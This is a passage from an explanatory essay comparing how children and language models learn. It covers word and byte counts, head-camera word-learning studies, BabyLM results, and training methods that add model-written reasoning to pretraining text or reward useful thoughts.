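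Xu and colleagues' reworded question also lets a model succeed with second-hand knowledge. Someone born without a sense of smell could correctly say that people experience roses by smelling them. Collins's colour-blind participants used this kind of knowledge to convince judges that they saw colours normally. Xu and colleagues defend the wording by arguing that a model still has to answer from its own internal representations, which come from text that people wrote. That is a good reason to treat the ratings as evidence about what text contains, but they are weak evidence of anything beyond knowledge of how people talk.

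Low agreement is hard to interpret too. People rarely discuss how much "justice" involves the torso, so a model may answer that question badly even if it has learned a lot about how torsos move. Similarly, a model may list few feelings for an abstract word because it has learned to write like a dictionary.

Knowledge of how people talk can also be knowledge of the world. The blind participants who said hippos have fur were applying what is generally true of mammals to an animal they had never seen, not repeating a phrase they had heard. The same inference would have been correct for a bear. A text-only model can similarly work out that adding 50 grams of water will make a dough stickier, even if no page describes that particular dough. It has much less information for predicting how sticky the dough will feel to someone who has been kneading it for ten minutes.

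A stronger test would use experiences that nobody has written about. Researchers could make unfamiliar materials and have one group of people handle them and compare how sticky, springy or slippery they feel. Text-only models would then predict those comparisons from the ingredients and measurements alone. A second group of people, who had handled similar materials but not these, would make the same predictions from the same information. If the models were as accurate as the second group, it would be hard to explain their success by knowledge of what people usually say.

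## Comparisons with how children learn

Children handle materials for years before they can read about them. By the time they start school, they talk fluently and know a lot about how objects behave, although they have heard only a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the data children get, the way they learn from it, and what they inherit through evolution.

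### Counting words

By the age of about 12, a child has heard up to 100 million words. The estimate is based on a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, who made all-day recordings of children under four and used software to count the adult words spoken around them. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on a child's quantity of words, worked from a range of 2 million to 7 million words a year. Over 12 years, that is 24 million to 84 million words, and they rounded the upper figure to 100 million.

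Meta's Llama 3.1 models trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

At three quarters of a word per token, the ratio falls to about 110,000. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) instead gives ranges of 10 million to 100 million words for early childhood and 1 trillion to 10 trillion for models, which put the ratio between 10,000 and a million. All these figures for children are rough because they extrapolate from toddlers to older children and leave out what children read.

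The ratio compares how many words models and children take in, but not how much they learn from them. Llama 3.1 can summarise a contract and write a computer program, which few 12-year-olds can do, so some of the extra words gave it extra knowledge. To compare how efficiently children and models learn, researchers have to train a model on the amount of data a child gets and see what it learns.

### Counting bytes

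LeCun thinks that counting words misses most of what children learn from, because they learn mainly by looking. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or about 11 hours a day, and that the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, one byte for each of about two million nerve fibres:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At roughly four bytes per token, the Llama 3.1 corpus comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in about one to two times as much data as a large language model.

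The multiplication is right, but a byte from the eye is worth much less than a byte of text. A child who stares at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, about the size of 200 novels, and most of it repeats what arrived a moment earlier. LeCun has replied that systems need redundancy to learn by prediction. If the wall looks the same after the child glances away and back, the child can learn that walls stay put. This is a good reason to think video can teach a lot, but the number of bytes doesn't measure how much.

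LeCun's own research points to the same problem. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss why models that predict text have done much better than models that predict video, which LeCun worked on for at least ten years. A model can give a probability to every possible next word, because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame. LeCun's solution is to train a system to discard the details it can't predict. He compares this to the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature without tracking each molecule's position. If a learner has to discard most of what reaches the eye, the amount of visual data it receives is a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

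People born blind receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes in LeCun's calculation, yet they reason normally. Those bytes therefore aren't necessary for learning to think, at least for someone who has the other senses.

Neither count includes evolution, which may have contributed to children's efficiency by shaping what infants attend to and how they learn. The most useful point in LeCun's count is that children hear words while looking at the world. Researchers have tested what difference this makes by training models on what individual children saw and heard.

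### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used recordings from a camera that one child wore now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

Their model has one network that turns a frame into a vector and another that does the same for an utterance. A score measures how similar the two vectors are. Training raises the score when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment and lowers it when they don't:

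loss = −log (e^(score of the true frame) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the frames compared)

Suppose a parent says "want the ball?" and the model compares the words with four frames, one of which is the true match. With invented scores of 2 for the true frame and 1, 0 and 0 for the others, the true frame gets a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. If training raises the true frame's score to 3, its probability rises to 0.81 and the loss falls to 0.21. The training data has no labels showing which word matters or where in the picture to look, but over many moments "ball" occurs with round objects more often than "want" does.

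To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures, so guessing would score 25%. One set of pictures came from the child's own videos and covered 22 common things such as cars, cribs and stairs. The other showed 64 kinds of object on a plain white background. For comparison they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web:

| Model | Child's own videos | Objects on white |
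|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances paired with random frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The result in the second row shows that the model had to connect words to sights to do well. It was nearly as good as CLIP in familiar surroundings, which is impressive given that it was trained on 1% of one childhood. But the test pictures came from the same home as the training videos, so the model may have learned to recognise one particular crib rather than cribs in general. With new objects on a white background, it did only modestly better than guessing. Vong and colleagues also estimated that the model learned at least as much from one directly labelled picture as from seven ordinary utterances.

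Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalisations. The result supports this for a few dozen common nouns. It leaves open whether the same is true for verbs, sentences, or knowing what happens when a child drops a ball, which a model trained on still frames has little chance of learning.

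One child's recordings might also have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of video from that child and two others. They trained models of several designs separately on each child's recordings. Models trained on each child's recordings learned to match words with pictures, and the choice of recordings made more difference than the choice of design.

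### How often infants see what they hear about

Parents' speech doesn't describe what a child is seeing the way a caption describes an image. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied head-camera videos with 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 children aged 5 to 36 months. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched what the child was seeing. To check the scores, they asked people to match utterances with frames, and people did better on the pairs that CLIP scored higher.

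On average, only 12.6% of utterances closely matched what was in view, with some families around 16% and others around 8%. "There's your green chair" counted as a match, but much of the talk was like "when we go back to Ohio, you'll see lots of cows", or was between adults about something else. So the speech children hear also has a gap, because parents, like writers, often talk about things that aren't there and say little about what everyone can see.

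The true figure could be somewhat higher. Tan and colleagues looked only at what was in view during an utterance, so they would miss a parent who names a ball two seconds before the child turns to it. CLIP also made mistakes. For example, it gave a high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork visible. Still, the error would have to be very large for the words a child hears to match what the child sees as closely as captions match photographs.

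Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, examined what this does to learning. They trained two kinds of model on similar amounts of material from four sources. One kind matches pictures with words, as Vong and colleagues' model does, and the other writes captions. They then gave the models more than 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammatical constructions, using words from each model's own training data. Guessing would score 50%. They measured alignment by how different the scores of true pairs were from those of random pairs, with 0 for no difference and 1 for complete separation:

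| Training material | Alignment | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from infants' head cameras | 0.01 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Video from adults' head cameras | 0.02 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned images | 0.92 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Lin and colleagues' result looks much worse than Vong and colleagues', but the tests were very different. Vong and colleagues tested 22 things that the child often saw and heard about, using photographs from the child's own home. Lin and colleagues included rare words and whole sentences, with both realistic and cartoon pictures. Models trained on infant video can apparently learn to match common names to familiar sights without learning much that carries over to less familiar words and pictures.

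To see whether alignment was the cause, Lin and colleagues moved captions to the wrong images. The matching model scored 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters, and 48.8% with all of them. Alignment clearly matters, but even with only one caption in four correct, the model did much better than on infant video. Infant video may be worse aligned than that, since only about one utterance in eight matches the view. The utterances are also about half as long as the captions, and the pictures come from a camera on a moving head, so alignment probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

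Infants do learn from this kind of input. They begin linking words to things at 6 to 9 months, and by 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that models lack information infants use, including where a speaker is looking or pointing, what happened a few seconds ago, and what the infant's own hands are doing. The amount of input may matter too. The infant videos came to 863 hours, about 5% of the time that the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake.

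### What a family's conversation teaches a model

Feng and colleagues left out the pictures and trained small models on transcripts alone, from 20 English-speaking families with children under three. They built one model for each family and another from all the families together. The tests covered grammar, whether a new kind of thing inherits the properties of a larger category, and basic world knowledge, such as which of two events is more plausible. Guessing would again score 50%. For one of their models, the results were:

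| Training speech | Tokens | Grammar | Inherited properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of single families | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

With more transcribed speech, the models' grammar improved at an acceptable rate. Their judgments of word similarity improved slightly, with the correlation with human ratings rising from 0.05 to 0.15, but they learned almost nothing about the world. This is what we would expect from reporting bias. If a child sees a cup fall off a table and a parent says "oops", the transcript records only the "oops".

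However, 2.8 million tokens is at most about a year of speech, so the models may have had too little data. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between children and adults, and these models improved steadily on all four tests. But GPT-4 wrote the conversations after learning from a vast corpus, and it could have included facts that no parent would bother to mention. This means the results don't show that 200 million tokens of real family talk would have produced the same improvement.

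The families' data also differed in quality. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families scored several points apart, and varied language in a range of contexts improved scores. Feng and colleagues then tried to use the models to predict the age at which children learn to say particular words. A word's predictability to the models was no better a guide to that age than how often people said it, so the study offers little evidence that the models learned words the way the children did.

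### What 100 million words can do

BabyLM gives models far more text than those 20 families provided. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version, and may train on them up to about ten times. Only 28 million words of the standard 100-million-word corpus come from conversations with children, and the rest includes children's stories, film subtitles and articles from the simplified-English version of Wikipedia (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The number of words is comparable to what a child hears, but most of the content is different, and children don't hear all of it repeated ten times.

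*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent full results. The main grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an incorrect one paired with it. Some of the models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On basic world knowledge, most scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. None of the new entries in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline, which used the previous year's winning design.

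That design is still hard to beat. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% in early May. *Loop Before You Leap* (November 2026) reports 76.62% for its own entry and between 74.56% and 79.29% for three versions of the 2024 winner.

So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of the grammar that these tests measure. This counts against treating the factor of 150,000 as proof that models can't learn language from a human amount of text. Other results help explain what the extra words are for. Some of the BabyLM tests require extra training for each task. Charpentier and colleagues looked into prompting the models instead, but concluded that models trained on so little data don't develop a robust ability to learn from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after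 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. They also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks Grice's rules of conversation, for instance by saying too little.

BabyLM has tried to bring models closer to a child's circumstances, with limited success. One track provided pictures with the text, and another let a larger model teach a smaller one by correcting or scoring its writing. Choshen and colleagues report that no picture entry beat the organisers' baselines and no teacher entry beat the best text-only models, and in 2026 they merged both tracks into the main ones. Few teams had entered the picture track, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have held the models back. Feedback on writing is also a poor substitute for a parent handing a child a spoon, because the model cannot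 use the spoon to find out what it does.

### Choosing what to find out

LeCun told Manyika that infants of about eight months sit in a high chair and throw one toy after another on the floor. He said most six-month-olds haven't learned that every object falls, but ten-month-olds have, and a helium balloon then fascinates them. He sees curiosity as choosing an action because its result is uncertain, then correcting one's expectations when they are wrong.

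A learner who can choose needs much less data than one who has to take what comes. Developmental psychologists study this with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. Suppose that every time anyone has used the box, they have put blocks A and B on it together, and it has lit up. Four rules would explain this:

| Rule | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
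|---|---|---|---|
| Only A works | Lights up | Lights up | Dark |
| Only B works | Lights up | Dark | Lights up |
| Either works | Lights up | Lights up | Lights up |
| Both are needed | Lights up | Dark | Dark |

A thousand more records of A and B together would still fit all four rules, just as correct answers alone don't distinguish Ada's multiplication from Ben's. A child who tries A alone and then B alone will know the answer after two trials. A corpus does contain other people's experiments, such as the forum thread in which someone warmed up a kitchen and got a better loaf. But those people chose their experiments to answer their own questions, and a reader with a different question may find that nobody ran the experiment they need.

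In 2023 the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that the main difference between children and language models is that the models imitate, passing on what people already know, while children also look for the truth by trying things out. In one of their tests, people and models had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children aged three to seven usually chose the useful object in problems like this, as adults did. GPT-4, the best model of the time, came fairly close, but older models did much worse. The researchers also discussed blicket experiments, in which young children discovered unusual rules through play, while the models of the time had trouble inferring them from written descriptions.

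These results are dated because they concern models from 2023 and earlier, most of which had little or no training in trying things and learning from the results. The teapot problem has also been in print for years, so a current model that solves it may only be reproducing an answer from its training data. A fair repeat would use new objects and new rules, let the model choose its own trials, and compare how many it needed with how many a child needed. Even in 2023, the gap on the tool problems was shrinking quickly from one model to the next, which is evidence against the idea that imitation rules out this kind of answer altogether.

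In the same year, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the related claim that a learner can pick up how to experiment just by watching, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained an agent to imitate records of an expert who changed some variables in a small artificial system, saw which others responded, and used the findings to reach a goal. The agent could not experiment itself during training. When later allowed to act in new systems, with causal links that were not in its training data, it ran suitable experiments and used the results. The researchers also found that a language model trained only to predict text could apply a similar strategy to new cases after seeing a few worked examples, especially when these included explanations.

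Reading about blocks A and B placed on the box together can't show which one is a blicket. But a reader can learn from other people's investigations to test one block at a time, and can then do so if someone provides the blocks. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned this strategy from records of every trial an expert made, including those that turned up nothing, whereas most writers publish only the trial that worked.

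## Training experiments that restore the missing reasoning

Since the web has few complete records of how people reached their results, some researchers have a language model guess the missing reasoning. They then train a model on the guesses along with the original text, and see whether it solves more problems. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Two common tests are GSM8K, which has word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH, which has harder problems from school competitions.

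### Thinking between the words

The idea of learning unstated reasoning from ordinary web text goes back to *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024). In an earlier method, STaR, a model worked through sets of questions and then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers, which only works when the answers are known. Zelikman and colleagues wanted to use any text, so they judged the model's reasoning by how well it helped predict the words that came next.

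In *Quiet-STaR*, a language model writes several short thoughts after each token and uses each one to predict the next few tokens. Training then makes a thought more likely if it improved the prediction more than the other thoughts did. Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on mathematical web pages. Its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense, without training specific to either test. The gains were smaller when the model trained on C4, the general web corpus. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thought makes little or no difference to predicting most online text.

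They also point out that thoughts wouldn't help a perfect predictor, because it would already give every possible next word the right probability. Real models do a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing a thought lets them spread a hard prediction over several steps. A higher score may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from recovering what the writer was thinking.

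### Adding thoughts to the corpus

Ruan and colleagues treat web text as the compressed result of thinking, and they added the thoughts to the text before training. They cut 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences. They showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each chunk along with the three before it, and asked for the background knowledge and reasoning behind the chunk. The thoughts were more than twice as long as the pages.

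They then gave further pretraining to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Markers separated the thoughts from the original text. About half the time the thought came before its chunk, so that the model learned to think and then write. Otherwise it came afterwards, so that the model learned to infer a thought from finished text. Every version of the model trained on about 8 billion tokens in total, including repeats:

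| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts paired with their own chunks | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Ruan and colleagues emphasise the rise from 5.7% to 25.4%, which is the right comparison for a developer who has run out of new text. When new text is still available, the thoughts add 14 points rather than 20.

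Separating the thoughts from the passages they explained (fifth row) removed only about 15% of the improvement over the repeated pages on MATH, and about half of it on GSM8K. So a large part of the gain came from training on a lot of clear reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, whether or not it explained the text beside it.

The result also depends on the format of the model's reasoning during the test. For the score in the last row, the model reasoned between the same markers used in training. When the researchers made it reason in ordinary text instead, its MATH score fell to 20.3%, barely above the score for step-by-step paraphrases.

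### A model that improves its own thoughts

A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts might never get much better than GPT-4o-mini. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried to make TinyLlama improve by itself. They trained it on a small set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts to get it started, then had it write four possible thoughts for each chunk of a larger set of pages. Each thought got a weight:

weight = p(thought) × p(text | thought) ÷ q(thought | text)

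Here p(thought) is the probability the model assigns to the thought before seeing the chunk, p(text | thought) is how well the thought predicts the chunk, and q(thought | text) is the probability that the model writes the thought after seeing the chunk. Dividing by q(thought | text) stops the model from favouring a thought merely because it generates that thought often.

Suppose a baker writes, "So I moved the dough next to the oven." With invented probabilities, two possible thoughts compare like this:

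| Thought | p(thought) | p(text \| thought) | q(thought \| text) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth will help the yeast | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| The worktop is too crowded | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The program picks one thought at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks the first 79% of the time. Ruan and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the pages and the chosen thoughts, had it write better thoughts for the same pages, and repeated the process.

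One of the pages came from a homework forum. Someone asks for the price of a dryer, given that a washer and dryer cost 659 dollars together and the washer costs 91 dollars less. The reply calls the prices x and y and goes straight to the equations. The restored thought, which sits in front of this exchange in the training text, explains what each letter stands for, why the equations follow from the question, and how to put one into the other. The model got better at this over the rounds:

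| Round | What happens in the restored thought | Price of the dryer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtracts 91 from 659 and gets 578 instead of 568 | $380 |
| 2 | Subtracts correctly, but gives the washer's price as the dryer's | $284 |
| 4 | Works out the washer's price and adds 91 | $375 (correct) |

MATH scores rose through the third round, or through the fourth if the model was first trained on similar problems. The models also beat versions trained for the same amount of time on repeated passes through the raw pages. Writing eight possible thoughts per chunk worked better than writing one. But without the training on similar problems, GSM8K scores fell from round to round, though they stayed above those of models trained on raw pages. Ruan and colleagues suspect that so much mathematical text weakened the model's grasp of everyday language. In one case, the model misread a question about dividing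 pupils into groups, though an earlier version had answered it correctly.

### Court opinions and larger corpora

These gains might have reflected little more than extra practice at algebra. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, used two very different kinds of text: 150,000 passages from web pages on mathematics and science, and 150,000 from American court opinions. They had a model write a thought to go before each passage, then gave Gemma2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, further pretraining on the passages with or without the thoughts. These were its MMLU scores:

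| Further training | Science questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Court opinions | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Court opinions with thoughts | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Science passages | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Science passages with thoughts | 69.4% | 69.1% |

Court opinions with thoughts improved the model's science scores more than science passages alone did. The benefit was greatest on the hardest questions, where the model trained on science passages with thoughts scored 51.8%, compared with 41.3% for the original model. Thoughts made the training text longer, but models trained with them still scored higher at equal numbers of tokens. However, the test instructions included sample answers with thoughts in the same format, which may have favoured models already trained on it.

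Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, tried the idea in pretraining from scratch. After each document, they added a passage in which a model worked through the difficult parts as an expert reader might. They trained two models with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one with these passages and one without. The passages raised the score on GSM8K from 19.2% to 50.1% and on MATH from 9.1% to 21.8%, even though the model trained without them saw about three times as many documents.

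Part of the gain may come from a shift in subject matter. The added passages were longest for mathematics and physics, and about 50% longer for documents with advanced reasoning than for those with none. Adding them therefore raised the share of technical text in the training data, much as filtering for technical documents would.

### Rewarding useful thoughts

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, developed a method at NVIDIA that needs no second model to write the thoughts. The model writes a thought before predicting a token, and the training program rewards the thought according to how much it helped:

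reward = log p(next token | earlier tokens, thought) − log p̄(next token | earlier tokens)

The second term, marked with a bar, comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own recent versions, which predicts the next token without writing a thought first. In the bread recipe, the model gave "smooth" a probability of 0.25 after "Knead until the dough is". If a thought about how kneading changes dough raises this to 0.50, the reward is log 0.50 − log 0.25 = 0.69. If a thought about the price of flour lowers it to 0.20, the reward is −0.22. The model writes several thoughts for the same token, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

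*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) had introduced a simpler reward a few months earlier, based on whether the model predicted the right token. RLP's reward also increases with partial improvements, such as the rise from 0.25 to 0.50. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' own comparison, which used the same amount of computing for both methods, RLP averaged 42.9% on mathematics and science tests, and the earlier method averaged 35.7%.

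They also checked whether the advantage survived later training on sample solutions and checkable problems. The scores are again averages over mathematics and science tests:

| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Same, with more ordinary pretraining | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Same, with RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron, 12 billion weights | 42.8% | 65.3% |
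| Same, with RLP near the end of pretraining | 61.3% | 68.1% |

Writing thoughts takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also compared RLP with ordinary pretraining using equal amounts of computing. This allowed ordinary pretraining to use 35 times as much text, but RLP still scored 5 points higher.

RLP may mostly bring out what a model has already learned. The 12-billion-weight model had already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, and RLP used only 250 million more. The model's score on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, rose from 54% to 79%. It could hardly have learned that many facts from so little text, so it probably got better at using facts it already had. Later training gave the ordinary model much of the same benefit, which would explain why RLP's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8.

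Hatamizadeh and colleagues also report gains from general web material, but they describe that material as question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages. A typical product page or personal blog has much less reasoning to recover.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a teacher, meaning a model that writes training text for another, insert thoughts at suitable points within a passage to teach reasoning before the later stages of training begin. *PonderLM-2*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a model that reasons without words by computing an intermediate vector before predicting each token and feeding it back into itself. A model with 1.4 billion weights trained this way did better than an ordinary one with 2.8 billion trained on the same 300 billion tokens. No teacher was involved and nobody can read the vectors, so the gain must come from the extra computation and what the model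 learned to do with it.

Giving models a better way to represent finished text may also help. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) built a small model that stores each sentence as one vector and uses these vectors when it generates later sentences. They estimate that an ordinary model would need 5% to 8% more text to predict text equally well. This gain is much smaller than those from written thoughts, though the tests were different.

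### What the teacher adds

The largest gains came from experiments in which a teacher model wrote the explanations, and a teacher can add knowledge that the original page didn't even imply. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, which had trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, as the teacher for their 8-billion-weight model. They note that their model's average score came close to that of Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on 150 times as much text. But their model also benefited indirectly from all the text Qwen3-8B had trained on. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on model-written explanations is efficient, but weaker evidence that the original documents contained the missing knowledge.

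Some of the experiments limit what a teacher could have contributed. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write both the paraphrases and the thoughts, so a better teacher can't explain the six-point gap on MATH between step-by-step paraphrases and paired thoughts. The gap could still come from GPT-4o-mini putting more of its knowledge into the thoughts. Ishibashi and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma2-9B as the teacher, which is the same size as the model they trained. That makes a large transfer of facts less likely, although the chat version had been trained further than the original.

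Wang and colleagues also compared teachers of different sizes, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights as the pupil. The pupil of a teacher with 1.5 billion weights outscored the pupil of a teacher with 7 billion on six of eight tests, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. If the benefit came mainly from the teacher's knowledge, the larger teacher should have produced better thoughts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's explanations may be easier for another small model to learn from. But both teachers came from the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models, so even the smaller one may have been better at mathematics than its pupil.

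Quiet-STaR and RLP provide a stronger control because the model writes its own thoughts, and both still produced gains. Ruan and colleagues' repeated rounds are an intermediate case, because TinyLlama improved by training on its own thoughts but had first learned the format from GPT-4o-mini. Even a model with no teacher may have benefited from solutions written by other models, since its original pretraining corpus could include them.

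These controls make it hard to attribute the whole effect to a stronger teacher. Part of it seems to come from making reasoning explicit, but nobody has measured how much.

### Guesses, not records

None of these methods checks a restored thought against what the writer actually thought. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' examples, a court explains why it will black out certain details of companies' bids. In the restored thought, which the researchers wanted to sound human, an imaginary judge wonders what the rules cover, dismisses an argument as too generic, and exclaims "Aha!" at the idea that publication would help competitors. The real judge may have reasoned this way, copied the decision from an earlier case, or signed a clerk's draft.

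These thoughts resemble the explanations in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, where people accounted for their choices with plausible general theories. Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction doesn't solve this problem. Before the line "17 x 6 = 102", a thought describing Ada's column multiplication and one describing Ben's repeated addition can both make the answer certain, so RLP rewards them equally. Similarly, if the baker in the earlier example really moved the dough because the worktop was crowded, Ruan and colleagues' procedure would usually select the wrong thought.

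A restored thought can also be false. On one page in Ruan and colleagues' corpus, a commenter asks why water going down a drain always spirals the same way if only random currents are responsible. The thought GPT-4o-mini added attributes the spiral to the Earth's rotation, whose effect in a sink is far too weak to matter. That explanation may be a good guess about what the commenter believed, but the training text presents it as background knowledge.

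If a model only has to solve equations, it doesn't matter whether the writers actually had the thoughts that were restored. It matters more if the model has to predict pupils' mistakes or explain why a court decided as it did. Researchers could use think-aloud transcripts to check how often restored thoughts match real ones, at least for problems that people can talk through. The existing experiments measured test scores instead, so they support the claim that explicit reasoning makes text easier to learn from, but they don't show that models have recovered human thinking.

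### Four useful habits

What people do when they get stuck may matter more than the steps of a finished solution. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

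They looked for four habits in the models' attempts:

| Habit | Example in the game |
|---|---|
| Working backwards | 32 is 8 × 4, so look for an 8 |
| Setting subgoals | First make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 |
| Backtracking | 25 + 30 is 55, which 3 and 4 can't turn into 32, so try something else |
| Checking | 30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32 |

Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two models with 3 billion weights on the game. Both started with low scores, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 reached about 60% and Meta's Llama 3.2 only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen had shown far more of the four habits than Llama, which had shown hardly any. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely backtracked. This suggests that a model can be trained on a vast amount of text without learning to backtrack, as one would expect if most writers delete their false starts. Qwen's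 developers may have used text with more reasoning in it. Wang and colleagues also suggest that this could explain why their method helped Llama models more than Qwen models.

The researchers then gave Llama sample attempts, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. Samples that led to wrong answers worked as well as samples that led to right ones, as long as they showed the habits. But samples with an empty thought, or with filler of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%. So extra room to calculate was not enough in this case. Filler gives a model more steps but no guidance on how to use them, whereas the model learns to use the vectors in *PonderLM-2*.

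Reinforcement learning also changed the habits. When the samples showed all four habits, Llama learned to backtrack and check more often, but to set subgoals and work backwards less often. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until it found the answer. A model's written reasoning can therefore become less explicit as its skill improves.

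Claude's samples were specific to one game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to supply the habits through pretraining. They filtered OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, to make the habits more common, and further pretrained Llama on it. Llama then improved as much as Qwen did with reinforcement learning. This is some of the most direct evidence that what writers include or leave out affects what a model can learn later. It comes from small models and a single number game, so it is less certain that the same four habits would matter as much in medicine or law. If they do, the post "third loaf, still a brick, starting to think it's not the yeast" could be valuable training data even though its author hasn't found the answer.

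### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Developers can also skip the restored thoughts and reward a model for getting answers right, so nobody has to show it how a person would solve the problem. This requires problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the program marks the answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely.

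*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that this can work on a large scale. Developers normally train a model on sample solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this stage for its first version, R1-Zero, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). R1-Zero received rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. It became good at reasoning, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language.

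R1-Zero learned to reason without examples written for that purpose, but it still had human reasoning to learn from, because it started from a model pretrained on a large corpus in several languages. Ruis and colleagues found that such corpora include pages that teach procedures, and that other models draw on these pages when they solve problems. R1-Zero also mixed languages in odd ways, which shows that useful reasoning doesn't have to look like anything a person would write.

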